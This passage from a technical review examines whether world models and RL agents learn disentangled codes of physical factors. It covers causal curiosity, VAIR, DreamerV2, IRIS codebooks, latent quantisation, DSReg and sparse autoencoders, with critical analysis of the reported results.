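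This is good evidence that the hand can detect small differences in mass in a simulator. A real robot might not, because sensor noise could hide a difference of 0.2 g. The procedure also discards the middle third of every range it divides. By the last level, the 64 pairs of ranges together cover only about 6% of the original range. A cube with a mass in a discarded gap belongs to neither group, so the test doesn't show that the agent could measure an arbitrary mass this finely.

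In another experiment, the ranges kept their full width but the gap between them shrank to about 4% of that width, which is close to the example of the evenly spaced masses. The silhouette scores fell by an average of 24% for the cross-entropy method and 25% for PPO. The F1 score stayed at 1.00 in eight of the ten tests, but fell to 0.95 for spinning friction with the cross-entropy method and to 0.90 for mass with PPO.

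Much of the fall in the silhouette score comes from how the score works. If outcomes differ in proportion to the factor and the factor's values fill both ranges evenly, the score is 0.83 with the wide gap and 0.65 with the narrow one. That is a fall of 22%, even though the experiment measures the factor equally well in both cases. The stricter reward of Sontakke and colleagues would be negative for these outcomes with either gap, because neither gap is as wide as the two ranges combined.

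### Adding a second factor

The hardest tests let a second factor vary independently of the first. For example, the agent had to separate heavy cubes from light ones when both groups contained large and small cubes. The table gives the F1 scores, with the cross-entropy method first and PPO second.

| Factor to find | Mass also varies | Size also varies | Lateral friction also varies | Spinning friction also varies | Gravity also varies |
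|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | – | 0.85, 0.95 | 0.95, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | not tested |
| Size | 1.00, 1.00 | – | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Lateral friction | 0.85, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.60 | – | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Spinning friction | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.75, 1.00 | – | 0.65, 0.75 |
| Gravity | not tested | 0.90, 0.75 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | – |

Both planners always found size. Arana-Catania and Guo suggest that size changes where the fingers apply their force, whatever the cube's other properties. A simpler reason may be that the cube's starting position reveals its size. If the recorded position is that of the cube's centre, it is 2.5 cm higher for a 10 cm cube resting on the floor than for a 5 cm cube, so the agent could infer the size before the hand moves.

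Spinning friction was the hardest factor to find, with an F1 score of only 0.55 when size also varied. All the F1 scores in the table are multiples of 0.05, which would fit if each score were the share of 20 cubes sorted correctly. If so, 0.55 means 11 correct cubes, and sorting by coin toss would get at least 11 right 41% of the time.

The silhouette score, which can be computed without labels, did not reveal this failure. With the cross-entropy method, it was higher for spinning friction with varying size (0.70), where the sorting was close to chance, than for lateral friction with varying mass (0.47), where the F1 score was 0.85.

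Arana-Catania and Guo's results don't establish their claim that some of these situations are impossible to solve. When size varied, the cross-entropy method sorted the cubes by lateral friction perfectly, while PPO scored 0.60, so a suitable experiment existed and PPO didn't find it. The same may be true of spinning friction. The researchers didn't tune either planner, in order to compare situations under equal conditions, and the cross-entropy method tried only 5 plans in each of its 100 rounds.

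The table also leaves out the combination of mass and gravity because their effects partly cancel, but a method for separating causes should be tested on such pairs.

### Factors that cause one another

In their last set of tests, Arana-Catania and Guo linked the factors. In one model, gravity influenced lateral friction. In the other, gravity was a confounder, a common cause of both kinds of friction that made them vary together. Each link included some randomness, so gravity didn't fully determine the friction.

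| Links | Factor to find | F1, cross-entropy | F1, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity → lateral friction | gravity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gravity → lateral friction | lateral friction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gravity → both frictions | gravity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gravity → both frictions | both frictions together | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gravity → both frictions | lateral friction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gravity → both frictions | spinning friction | 0.95 | 1.00 |

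These scores are higher than those for unlinked factors, but they are weaker evidence of separation, because when factors vary together, an experiment that responds to one also gives information about the others. In the fourth row, the agent didn't have to separate the two frictions. In the last two rows, it did, but the researchers had restricted each of the other factors to a single range, so these tests resemble the ones with a single varying factor. To find out whether an experiment responds to gravity itself, a tester would have to run it on cubes whose friction is unrelated to gravity.

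Knowing the factors' values also doesn't show which factor causes which. Arana-Catania and Guo note that finding this causal structure requires another method and many more data points than their tests provided.

### Did the original experiments vary several factors?

The two papers disagree about whether the first causal curiosity agents were trained with only one factor varying at a time. According to Arana-Catania and Guo, the original work held all other factors constant in each experiment, and they report changing the released code so that several could vary at once. Sontakke and colleagues, however, state that their training blocks differed in several factors at once. The sizes of their collections fit this account, since the largest has 60 objects, which is the number of possible combinations of 5 masses, 6 sizes and 2 shapes.

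Both accounts could be partly right. Below the top of the tree, the agent works with blocks it has already sorted by earlier factors, which holds those factors roughly constant. The released code may also differ from the code behind the published results.

The drawing of the tree can be evidence that the reward isolates causes only if more than one factor varied. If all the other factors were constant, any experiment that produced two groups had to be sorting by the remaining one. If mass, size and shape all varied at once, the agents solved a problem at which the later planners sometimes failed even with labels. But the later tests also included friction and gravity, which the original collections held fixed, and mass was among the easier factors to find.

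### Which sets of experiments are enough?

The outcomes of one experiment can't guarantee that only one factor caused them. A set of experiments can provide more information, because a factor may affect some of them but not others. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues worked out when such a pattern means that a latent code must represent the factors separately.

Their theory concerns a physical system with fixed properties, a set of experiments, and an observation x that contains enough information to predict every outcome. An action-induced representation of the system has three components:

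- An encoder that turns x into a code z.
- For each experiment A, a list of the parts of the code that matter to it.
- For each experiment A, a decoder φ_A that predicts the outcome exactly from those parts alone. In symbols, y_A = φ_A(z_A), where z_A contains only the parts on the list.

Many codes fit this description, including some with useless or duplicate parts. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues therefore call a representation minimal if every part matters to some experiment, every outcome determines the parts on its list, and each part can vary slightly while the others stay the same. The second condition means one can also run the decoder backwards, from the outcome to the parts.

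Their theorem compares any two minimal codes for the same experiments. For any subset of these experiments, the parts of one code that every experiment in the subset uses determine the corresponding shared parts of the other code, and vice versa, regardless of what the remaining parts contain. If the subset shares just one part, that part must represent the same quantity in every minimal code. Only its scale can differ, as when one code stores a mass m and another stores m².

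The proof changes one part at a time:

1. Keep the shared parts of the first code fixed and change some other part slightly.
2. Because this part is not shared, at least one of the chosen experiments doesn't use it, so that experiment's outcome stays the same.
3. In the second code, this outcome determines all the parts that the experiment uses, including the shared ones. The shared parts of the second code therefore stay the same too.
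4. Repeat such steps until every unshared part has its new value. The shared parts of the second code never change, so they depend only on the shared parts of the first.
5. Swap the two codes and repeat the argument.

Step 4 needs a path of possible codes from the old values to the new ones. The theorem ensures this by assuming that the set of possible codes is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

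### Mass and charge

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an object that has mass m and electric charge q. One experiment measures the force of gravity on the object, mg. Another measures the force from a fixed electric field E, which is qE. A combined experiment measures both.

The codes (m, q) and (m², 2q) are both minimal, the second because masses are positive and each part still determines one property. The code (m, m + q) is not minimal. Predicting the electric force from it requires both parts, since q is the difference between them, but the force is a single number, qE, which can't determine both parts. Every minimal code for these three experiments keeps mass and charge separate.

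Suppose the researcher now drops the charge-only experiment and keeps the gravity experiment and the combined one. The code (m, m + q) then becomes minimal. The gravity experiment needs only the first part. The combined experiment needs both parts, but it produces two numbers, which are enough to determine them. The remaining experiments therefore give no reason to prefer q to m + q as the second part.

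Mass is still isolated because it is the only factor the two remaining experiments share. Charge is entangled even though the combined experiment measures it. An object with mass 2 and charge 3 has the code (2, 5), and one with mass 4 and charge 3 has the code (4, 7). The second part of the code changes although the charge is the same.

The simplest way to isolate a factor is to use an experiment that depends on that factor alone, but this isn't always necessary. Suppose one experiment depends on factors c₁ and c₂, and another on c₂ and c₃. If each outcome is detailed enough to determine both factors its experiment depends on, which requires at least two numbers, then c₂ is isolated because it is the only factor the experiments share.

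### Choosing experiments for blocks

The theorem also clarifies the problem of the heavy block and the rough floor. Assume that gravity is fixed and that a lift measures mass. A push of constant force F gives a sliding block an acceleration of F/m − μg, a single number that depends on both mass and friction. In a minimal code for the lift and the push, one part represents mass and the other represents the whole expression F/m − μg, so no part represents friction alone.

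A different second experiment, in which the hand releases each block at the same speed v, solves the problem. The block then slides a distance of v²/(2μg) before it stops. This distance doesn't depend on mass, so a minimal code for the lift and the slide has one part for mass and one for friction. The agent would have to find a way to release heavy and light blocks at equal speeds.

This guarantee applies to measured outcomes, such as the length of the slide, but not to the binary digits that causal curiosity produces. A yes-or-no outcome can't determine a continuous factor, so a code made of these digits can't meet the second condition for minimality when the factors are continuous. The digit from a slide wouldn't depend on mass, but the agent's search could still miss it if the friction values are evenly spaced.

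Some sets of experiments have no minimal code. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues give the example of three separate experiments that measure mg, qE/m and q. Each outcome is a single number, so each needs its own part, and the code has to be (m, q/m, q) up to order and scale. But the third part is the product of the other two, so it can't vary independently. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing here, even though the experiments measure mass and charge directly, which means that adding an experiment can remove the guarantee.

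Weakening the definition to cover such cases doesn't work either. The researchers consider experiments that measure q, m, qm and q/m, and require only the fewest independent parts and the shortest lists overall. The codes (q, m) and (qm, m) then do equally well, even though (qm, m) has no separate part for charge.

### A network with two encoders

To learn such codes from data, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues designed a variant of the variational autoencoder called VAIR. It divides the work of the usual single encoder between two:

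1. The first encoder receives the observation and outputs the mean of each part.
2. The second encoder receives only the action, meaning the choice of experiment, and outputs the variance of each part.
3. The network adds random noise with these variances to the means.
4. The decoder receives the noisy code and the action, and predicts the outcome of the experiment.

The means describe the system and stay the same whichever experiment follows. The variances indicate which parts matter. As in a β-VAE, the training penalty is lowest at a variance of 1, which hides the part's value in noise. Lowering the variance to 0.01 adds about 1.8 nats to the penalty, so the network lowers it only for parts that improve the prediction for that action.

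The theorem doesn't prove that VAIR finds a minimal code. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues give only an informal argument that the penalty should push training towards one. Like causal curiosity, VAIR doesn't need the factors' names or values. It does need a record of which action produced each outcome, and the researchers choose the set of actions.

### An artificial system with four factors

The first test used four factors, c₁ to c₄. Each observation was ten numbers, each the sine of a different random weighted sum of all four factors. The first action produced ten numbers that depended on c₁ and c₂, and the second produced ten that depended on c₂, c₃ and c₄. According to the theorem, only c₂ had to have its own part, because it was the only factor the two actions shared.

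VAIR used four of its six available parts. One had low noise for both actions and depended only on c₂. Another had low noise for the first action only and represented mainly c₁, with a slight influence from c₂. The other two had low noise for the second action only and mixed the factors behind that action's outcome.

The researchers compared VAIR with four other VAEs of similar size:

- One received no actions and had to rebuild the observation. Its training objective included a penalty on dependence between the parts of the code.
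- One received the observation and the action in a single encoder and had to predict the outcome. Its decoder could learn about the action only through the code.
- One had the same encoder but also gave the action to the decoder.
- The last combined this arrangement with the penalty on dependence.

They scored the codes with the mutual information gap (MIG), which is high when one part of the code is much more informative about a factor than any other part. They ran each model 20 times with new random data and reported the scores only as box plots. VAIR separated c₂ almost completely. The two models whose decoders received the action did better on c₂ than the standard VAE without actions, but significantly worse than VAIR.

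The plotted score for the model without actions is an average over all four factors, so it isn't directly comparable with VAIR's score for c₂ alone. The closest comparison is with the model that gives the action to both its encoder and its decoder, because it received the same information as VAIR. Its lower score suggests that VAIR's two separate encoders helped. In the single-encoder models, the means changed with the action. For the first action, for example, these models dropped c₃ and c₄ from the code.

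VAIR had an advantage only for the factor that the theorem covers. Its scores for the other three were much lower. When the researchers computed the scores separately for each action, the model with both the action in its decoder and the penalty on dependence had a higher average than VAIR for every factor except c₂. They suggest adding that penalty to VAIR but did not test the combination.

### A charged particle

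The second test resembled the mass-and-charge example, with trajectories in place of forces. In one action, a heavier object of known mass M and speed v_H hits the particle, which moves off at a speed of

2Mv_H / (M + m).

The effect of one action depends on the particle's mass but not on its charge. In the other action, an electric field accelerates the particle in proportion to qE/m, where q is the charge, E is the field strength and m is the mass. The observation contained both trajectories, each with 200 time steps. VAIR had two parts.

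One part of the code represented the mass and the other the ratio q/m, but neither represented the charge. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues explain that the path in the electric field depends only on q/m, so a particle with mass 1 and charge 2 follows the same path as one with mass 2 and charge 4. The code (m, q) would need both parts to predict this path, whereas (m, q/m) needs only one, so only (m, q/m) is minimal.

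This result agrees with the theorem, but it shows how the theorem's separation differs from the strict definition of a disentangled code. If mass (m) and charge (q) are the true factors, q/m mixes them. Each part of the code isolates what one experiment measures, so a person has to choose experiments that measure the factors of interest. A penalty that pushes the parts towards independence would work against this code, because m and q/m are dependent when m and q are independent.

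The researchers then added an uncontrolled magnetic field, which bends the particle's path by an amount that depends on both mass and charge, whichever action is taken. At low strength, the field hardly affected the code. As it grew stronger, both actions came to require both parts of the code, and each part became a mixture of mass and charge. Every reversible mixture of the two properties is then a minimal code, so neither the theorem nor the training favors one that keeps them separate.

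An agent that handles blocks could also have difficulty isolating a single factor if some property affected all its experiments. Sontakke and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping gravity and friction constant.

### Two qubits

The third test used pairs of qubits, the two-level systems that quantum computers use to store information. The state of a pair takes 15 numbers to describe. VAIR received the probabilities of 75 randomly chosen measurement results. The action specified one of 15 other measurements, and VAIR had to predict its average result. The code had 15 parts.

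After training, each measurement had its own part of the code, with low noise for that measurement and high noise for all others. Varying the test states in one of the 15 directions at a time changed only the matching part. The code was the Bloch representation, the standard description of a two-qubit state.

This is an easy case for the theory because every experiment depends on only one number. The separation again comes from the choice of experiments, and Muñoz-Gil and colleagues expect a different set of measurements to produce a completely different code. They did not run the four comparison models on the particle or the qubits, so these tests can't show whether simpler networks would find the same codes.

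The researchers also gave the second encoder, which had trained only on single measurements, weighted mixtures of two, three or four. The encoder lowered the noise in the right parts, and lowered it further for measurements with more weight. So what it had learned about which parts each measurement needs extended to new combinations. These mixtures don't correspond to real measurements, so there were no outcomes to predict.

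The researchers supplied the experiments in all three tests. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues propose combining VAIR with reinforcement learning, so that an agent could choose the actions that best separate the factors.

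## Do the codes of ordinary world models separate factors?

Most world models in reinforcement learning train only to predict images, rewards or their own future codes. This objective doesn't explicitly require separate factors, so any separation would be a side effect. Researchers have had two main reasons to expect it: discrete codes might be easier to read than continuous ones, and a network that has to solve many tasks might need to keep factors separate.

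### The categorical codes of DreamerV2

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced DreamerV2, an agent that learns to act entirely inside its world model. The model keeps a recurrent state h_t, which summarises the past, and computes a code z_t from h_t and the current image. Another network predicts z_t from h_t alone, so the agent can simulate a future without images.

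DreamerV2 replaced the previous Dreamer's Gaussian codes with categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a fixed list. *DreamingV2* (2022) uses a similar format, with 32 variables that take 32 values each, enough for about 10^48 different codes. The switch to categories was meant to improve prediction. According to *AD3* (2024), Hafner and colleagues argued that categories suit sudden changes and changes with several distinct outcomes. For example, a door may be open or closed in the next frame, but a Gaussian prediction also assigns probability to the positions in between.

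A code can be discrete without giving each factor its own variable. Suppose an object is in column x and row y of a 32 by 32 grid, with every cell equally likely. The codes (x, y) and (x, (x + y) mod 32) both identify the cell, and in both codes the two variables are independent and uniform. But in the second code, (x + y) mod 32 alone carries no information about the row.

The training loss is the sum of the prediction errors for the image, the reward and the end of the episode, plus a KL term that measures how far z_t is from its prediction. The KL term gives a weak incentive to separate some factors, because the model predicts each variable in z_t independently given h_t. For example, if a door and a lamp each change state independently with 10% probability per step, the KL term averages 0.94 bits per step for the code (door, lamp). If the second variable instead records whether the two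 states match, it changes with 18% probability, and the KL term rises to 1.15 bits.

The incentive disappears when h_t already determines what happens next, as it often does in a video game. Hafner and colleagues also weighted the KL term by only 0.1 on Atari games. In addition, the model can store factors in h_t, which isn't categorical. CODEX clustered whole codes, so it doesn't settle whether DreamerV2's variables hold separate factors.

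### Codebooks

Vector quantisation is another way to make a code discrete. The encoder outputs a vector, and the network replaces it with the nearest vector in a learned list called a codebook. The position of that vector in the list serves as a symbol. The agent IRIS turns each 64-by-64-pixel image into a grid of 16 such symbols. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the next symbols from the past symbols and actions.

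If one symbol always stood for water and another for stone, a person could read the agent's code. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) found several studies that suggested codebooks were readable in this way, but few that measured it and none that examined an agent with a world model.

### What 512 symbols stood for in Crafter

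Eaton and colleagues trained an unmodified IRIS agent in the survival game Crafter. Its codebook had 512 codes, meaning individual vectors. They tested the codes as follows:

1. Record the trained agent for 714 episodes, which gave 127,434 transitions.
2. For each code that the model used in an image, compute a heat map of the pixels that mattered most for it. They used Grad-CAM, which derives such maps from a network's activations and gradients, and masked out the other codes.
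3. Cut out the regions with high values.
4. Pass these crops through ResNet50, an image network trained on the ImageNet photographs, to get a vector for each crop.
5. For each code, average the cosine similarity between its crops' vectors and their mean. A code that always stands for the same thing should score high.
6. Compare the result with crops drawn at random.

For most codes, the similarity was barely higher than for random crops. A few codes had a clear subject, such as grass, stone, water or the numbers in the agent's inventory, but some of these had exceptions. The researchers also drew a t-SNE map of the crops for the ten most consistent codes with at least 500 crops each. Only a handful of these codes formed strong clusters, and some had several clusters.

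Combinations of codes might carry the meaning instead. The two pairs of codes that occurred together most often had very consistent crops, but each pair appeared in only about 0.1% of observations. The most frequent pair appeared in only one episode, where successive images look alike anyway.

Eaton and colleagues attribute the result to training, which doesn't force each code to hold a single object. The decoder always rebuilds the whole image from all the codes together, so it doesn't matter which code carries which object. The encoder is also deep enough for each of the 16 vectors to depend on the entire image, so a code in the top left corner can carry information about a cow in the bottom right.

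### How far to trust the heat maps

The researchers dropped the heat maps that were zero everywhere, about 90% of the total. The remaining 205,231 covered 477 of the 512 codes. If empty maps occur mainly in certain situations, such as dark or uniform scenes, the remaining maps give a biased picture of what a code stands for.

The image network may also be unreliable here, because it learned from photographs and the crops are small pieces of blocky game graphics. If it gives grass and water similar vectors, random crops will score as similar to each other, and even a perfect code will score barely higher. The network did pick out some consistent codes, so it can detect some differences, but it could have missed others. The score also overstates the consistency of rare codes, since a code with a single crop has a similarity of exactly 1 to its own mean.

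Crafter records what occupies each square, so the researchers could have computed the mutual information between each code and the material in the region it influences. This would have been a better test, and it would have removed the need for game images, though not for heat maps.

The crops that Eaton and colleagues print support their conclusion independently of the similarity score, because the crops for most codes are too varied for a person to summarise. One such agent is enough to show that a codebook doesn't guarantee readable symbols, but not how often codebooks fail to produce them.

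### A short list of values for each part

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, changed the codebook so that it does favour separation. In latent quantisation, each part of the code is a single number with its own short list of permitted values. If f(x)_j is the encoder's output for part j and V_j is that part's list, then

z_j = the value v in V_j that minimises |f(x)_j − v|.

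If a code has two parts with five possible values each, ten learned numbers define all 25 possible codes. When training adjusts one of these numbers, all five codes that contain it change. This encourages the decoder to treat the value consistently, for instance as "red" whatever the shape. Hsu and colleagues also use unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, to favour simple mappings between codes and images.

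They tested the method on four sets of images with known factors, including photographs of a real robot arm (MPI3D). Their main score, modularity, is like the disentanglement score in DCI but based on mutual information.

| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
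| Vector quantisation | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Latent quantisation | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The average fell to 0.68 when all parts shared one list of values, and to 0.63 without weight decay. Vector quantisation with weight decay came fairly close to the full method on these scores, so part of the full method's advantage in the table comes from weight decay.

The codes still don't meet the strict definition of disentangled. Each part had ten values, but some factors had up to 40, so the encoder had to spread those factors over several parts. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the test images may suit their method unusually well, because the factors in them are discrete too. They also don't know why the method works as well as it does.

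None of these experiments involved an agent. ALDA, whose traversals appeared earlier, uses this kind of code in reinforcement learning, but the evidence that it separates factors is mainly pictures. *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (2023) presents another method with categorical codes. In its traversals, colour, size and camera angle were separate, but an object's shape was still partly mixed with the robot arm's position, even when some of the data had labels.

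### Adding symbols to a finished model

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, tried to extract symbols from V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained without them. The encoder had learned by predicting the codes of hidden parts of videos. Liu froze it and trained a small layer on top that assigns each of the encoder's vectors to one of eight codebook entries. The data were 48 videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching.

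Training used five of the eight entries, and the same entry was the most common for all five activities. It covered nearly all archery videos, about 90% of bowling videos and 70% of marching videos. Liu reports mutual information between the symbol and the activity of 0.036 bits for archery and bowling, and 0.117 bits for archery and marching. These frequencies give 0.05 and 0.17 bits, which match the published figures only if those are in nats. The information is small in either case, since a symbol that perfectly distinguished two equally common activities would provide 1 bit.

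Liu considers the differences highly significant, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less. However, as Liu also notes, the tests treat related patches of the same video as independent observations, when the real sample is nine or ten videos per activity. Counted by video, the difference between archery and bowling is a single video, and the difference for marching is about three videos out of ten. If three of twenty videos are exceptions, all three will belong to the same activity by chance 21% of the time.

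The study also didn't vary any factor on its own. Liu chose archery and bowling to represent different ways of gripping an object, but the two activities also differ in setting, equipment and background. The study involved no agent, and the model received no actions. Liu plans to use controlled videos and larger codebooks in later stages. So far, the study shows only that one can attach a codebook to a trained encoder, not that the codebook's symbols correspond to factors.

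### What probes find in trained world models

Information may be present even when a symbol is unreadable. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes to recover positions and scores in the Atari games Breakout and Pong from IRIS and from DIAMOND, a world model that generates images by removing noise. The table gives the best R² of a linear probe in Breakout.

| Factor | IRIS | DIAMOND |
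|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | over 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Pong, R² for the ball was 0.97 or higher in both models. Probes on an untrained model failed for every factor. Raw pixels predicted the paddle and the score as well as the trained codes did, so training made only the ball's position easier to read. In IRIS, almost all of this improvement came from the image encoder. The transformer raised R² for the ball's horizontal position from 0.83 to 0.85.

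Zhang then shifted the internal state of IRIS along the direction that a probe had found for each factor. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these directions. But a larger shift in almost any direction should change the predictions more, and the paper reports no shifts in random directions. The paper also measures how much the predicted symbols changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. Since each probe received a whole layer of the network, none of these results shows whether a factor has its own part of the code.

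Good game scores cannot replace such tests. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents with world models, including DreamerV3 and DIAMOND. They froze each finished world model and trained a new policy inside it. STORM's average score in the real game fell from 18.7 to −21, the lowest possible, and the other four agents' scores fell by between 15 and 32 points. In the frozen models' simulated games, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason.

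Lu and colleagues suspected that the ball is too small to affect an image-prediction loss much. When they added an extra penalty for errors in the ball's pixels, four of the five models became better for training agents. The agents may do well despite their poor models partly because they keep correcting the models with new experience. A successful agent's world model can therefore represent a factor poorly even when that factor is essential to the task.

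### Undoing the rotation in a predictive code

Some world models predict future codes without reconstructing images. Among these, LeJEPA is the clearest case of a code that need not separate the true factors, because Klindt and colleagues proved that its best code can be any rotation of them. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in experiments. A linear probe on the full code of a trained LeJEPA recovered the factors well, but individual parts of the code still mixed them. PCA and other standard rotations computed from the codes alone didn't help, because the codes form a round Gaussian cloud.

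DSReg finds the right rotation by looking at which observed quantities each part affects. Suppose a block's position affects only pixel 1, while the lighting affects pixels 1 and 2. In a code that separates them, there are three links between parts and pixels. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, both parts affect both pixels, which makes four. The method therefore looks for the rotation with the fewest links:

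1. Train LeJEPA as usual and freeze its code h.
2. At many points in the data, estimate a matrix B of how the observations x change with h, using a regression on neighbouring examples.
3. Find the rotation R that minimises the average sum of the absolute entries of BRᵀ, a smooth stand-in for the number of links.
4. Use Rh as the new code.

The researchers prove that an exact count of the links recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if no two factors affect the same set of observed quantities and their effects don't cancel out. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another.

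A single block that can slide anywhere in the picture violates this condition, since its horizontal and vertical positions can each affect every pixel. The practical version may still separate the two positions, because at any moment a small sideways movement changes the pixels at the block's left and right edges, while a small vertical movement changes those at the top and bottom.

In the experiments, DSReg brought the match between parts and factors close to the maximum wherever the condition held. For encoders trained on images, it did as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. When two factors affected the same quantities, it could not separate them, as the theory predicts.

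These experiments also compare the separated code with a rotated copy of itself, a control that most transfer studies lack. The separated code did better in all six tests where a small module could use only a few parts of the code, including image editing, control learned from little data and the detection of unexpected events. Probes on the whole code did equally well with both versions. All the tests used simulated or rendered scenes, and Zheng and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on a physical robot.

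### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is also applied to a trained network, but it can split the network's internal vector into many more parts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes how one works on a robot's policy. Almost every number in the internal vector x is non-zero. The sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds x from a few of them at a time. A penalty, usually on the sum of the features' activations, keeps most activations at zero. To test whether the policy uses a feature, researchers steer the feature by holding it at a high value while the policy runs.

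*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a transformer agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sorts shapes into four buckets, and one of two hidden rules determines the right bucket for each shape. The rule is a hidden property, like a block's mass. The agent first imitated scripted examples, then trained with reinforcement learning. It learned to try one rule and switch to the other if the game rejected the move.

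The researchers compared features with the shape and bucket the agent chose. They selected features that were right at least 80% of the time when active, then counted how many of the relevant decisions activated at least one of these features.

| Concept | Decisions covered | Correct when any selected feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 79% | 72% |
| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51% |

The high coverage comes with more false alarms, as the last column shows. Each selected feature is fairly precise, but the features make different mistakes, which add up when many features count as one group. For buckets, nearly half the alarms are false. The sparse autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's actions, which include the chosen shape and bucket. The scores therefore don't measure whether the network represents the hidden rule separately.

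Individual features are easier to interpret, but they don't correspond to single factors. One was active when the agent put a circle into bucket 1 at the start of an episode, a move that succeeds about half the time. Another was active when it correctly put a square into bucket 2. These features combine shape, bucket and the stage or outcome of the game. One feature is numbered 8,720, so the dictionary has thousands of features, whereas the vectors inside the agent have only 256 numbers. With so many features, the dictionary can have separate entries for common situations without isolating the factors that make them up. Tan and colleagues didn't alter any features to see whether the agent's behaviour changed, so the match with behaviour is only a correlation.

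### Does training on many tasks separate factors?

A network trained on one task can ignore factors irrelevant to it, but many different tasks together may require all the factors. Johnston and Fusi reported in 2023 that networks trained on several tasks develop codes in which factors lie along separate directions. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) had already found that standard separation scores rise when networks train on many automatically generated tasks.

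Vafidis and Bhargava (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, give a theoretical reason. Their networks receive noisy evidence over time and answer several yes-or-no questions about it. For illustration, suppose the questions are whether m + s and m − s are positive, where m is a block's mass and s its size on centred scales. An accurate network must also estimate the confidence of each answer, which depends on how far the block is from that question's dividing line. The two distances together determine m and s. The researchers prove that networks which solve such tasks optimally must contain these coordinates, and they found them in trained recurrent networks.

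However, Vafidis and Bhargava call a code disentangled if the factors lie along roughly perpendicular directions, so a rotated code also qualifies. Their tasks also come with correct answers that depend on the factors, which is more help than an agent gets from rewards alone.

The breadth of current world models doesn't test the idea either. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but leaves training a single world model across domains to future work. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a newer model, in the style of Dreamer 4, that was trained on 200 tasks together. Its image code again uses continuous numbers, and its encoder learned only to rebuild video frames, without actions or rewards. The variety of tasks could therefore influence the code only through what the frames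 showed, and Jha and colleagues had to add separate groups by design.

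## Do agents separate what they control from what they do not?

A coarser form of disentanglement divides the code into two or four groups of parts and requires only that each group hold the right kind of content, rather than that each part hold a single factor. For example, one group might hold everything the agent controls, such as a block's position, and another the moving background. The first group may mix the block's two coordinates in any way, as long as it leaves out the background.

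### Two ways to divide the content

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the two usual divisions with the example of a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The movement scares away a bird, the weather is fine, and a plane crosses the sky.

| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Actions affect it | curtain | bird |
| Actions don't affect it | weather | plane |

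A method needs only observations and actions to divide a code by controllability, but it also needs the reward as a training signal to divide the code by relevance to the reward. The reward gives information about some factors, though it isn't a label. What counts as relevant changes with the task. For example, the bird would matter if the task were to photograph it. Some methods also use other hints. *MIST-WM*, from *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, learns a mask that keeps only the task-relevant parts of a code, and it trains the mask on rewards and, where available, written task instructions.

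### One predictor with the action and one without

In *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World*, an early attempt, Sawada (2018) trained two autoencoders together, one for an object the agent moves and one for obstacles that move at random. Their outputs had to sum to the image. The first autoencoder also had a selectivity objective, like that of Bengio and colleagues, which required its parts to respond separately to different actions.

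The obstacle network sometimes drew the agent's object as well. In one environment where this happened, parts of the object network's code still tracked the object's coordinates with correlations of up to 0.996. A high score for the right group therefore doesn't show that the wrong group lacks the same information. Sawada solved the problem by first training the object network alone, which taught it to ignore obstacles.

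Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, predict future codes instead of rebuilding images. Their encoder outputs a controllable part z^c and an uncontrollable part z^u, and trains on four losses:

- The controllable loss is the error of a network that predicts the next z^c from the whole current code and the action.
- The uncontrollable loss is the error of a network that predicts the next z^u from the current z^u alone.
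- The contrastive loss pushes the codes of different observations apart. Without it, the encoder could give every image the same code, which would be perfectly predictable.
- The adversarial loss involves a third network, which tries to predict z^u from z^c. The encoder trains to make this network fail.

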